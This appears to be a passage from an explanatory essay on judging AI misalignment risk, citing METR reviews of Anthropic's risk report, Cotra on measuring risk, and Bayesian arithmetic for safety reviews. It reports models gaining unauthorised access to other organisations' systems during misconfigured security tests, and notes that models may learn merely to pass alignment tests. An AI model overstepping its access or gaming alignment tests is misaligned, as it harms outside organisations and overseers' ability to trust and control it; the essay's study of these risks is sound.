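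In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

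The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

This judgment is more useful than a general claim about human fear because it is based on what the models can do, and it becomes less reassuring if their capabilities grow. The claim that people dread new technologies would apply equally to a harmless chatbot and to a system that could escape human control.

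Direct evidence can also be mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. The incidents are evidence that a model can do real damage when its instructions are wrong, but much weaker evidence that it would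 try to harm people.

Better access to the models would not remove all uncertainty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

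The arithmetic used for alarm also applies to a reassuring safety review. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being seriously dangerous, and a review would clear 95% of safe models. A favourable result lowers the probability of danger only to about 1.3% if the review would also clear 60% of dangerous models, but to about 0.1% if it would clear just 5% of them.
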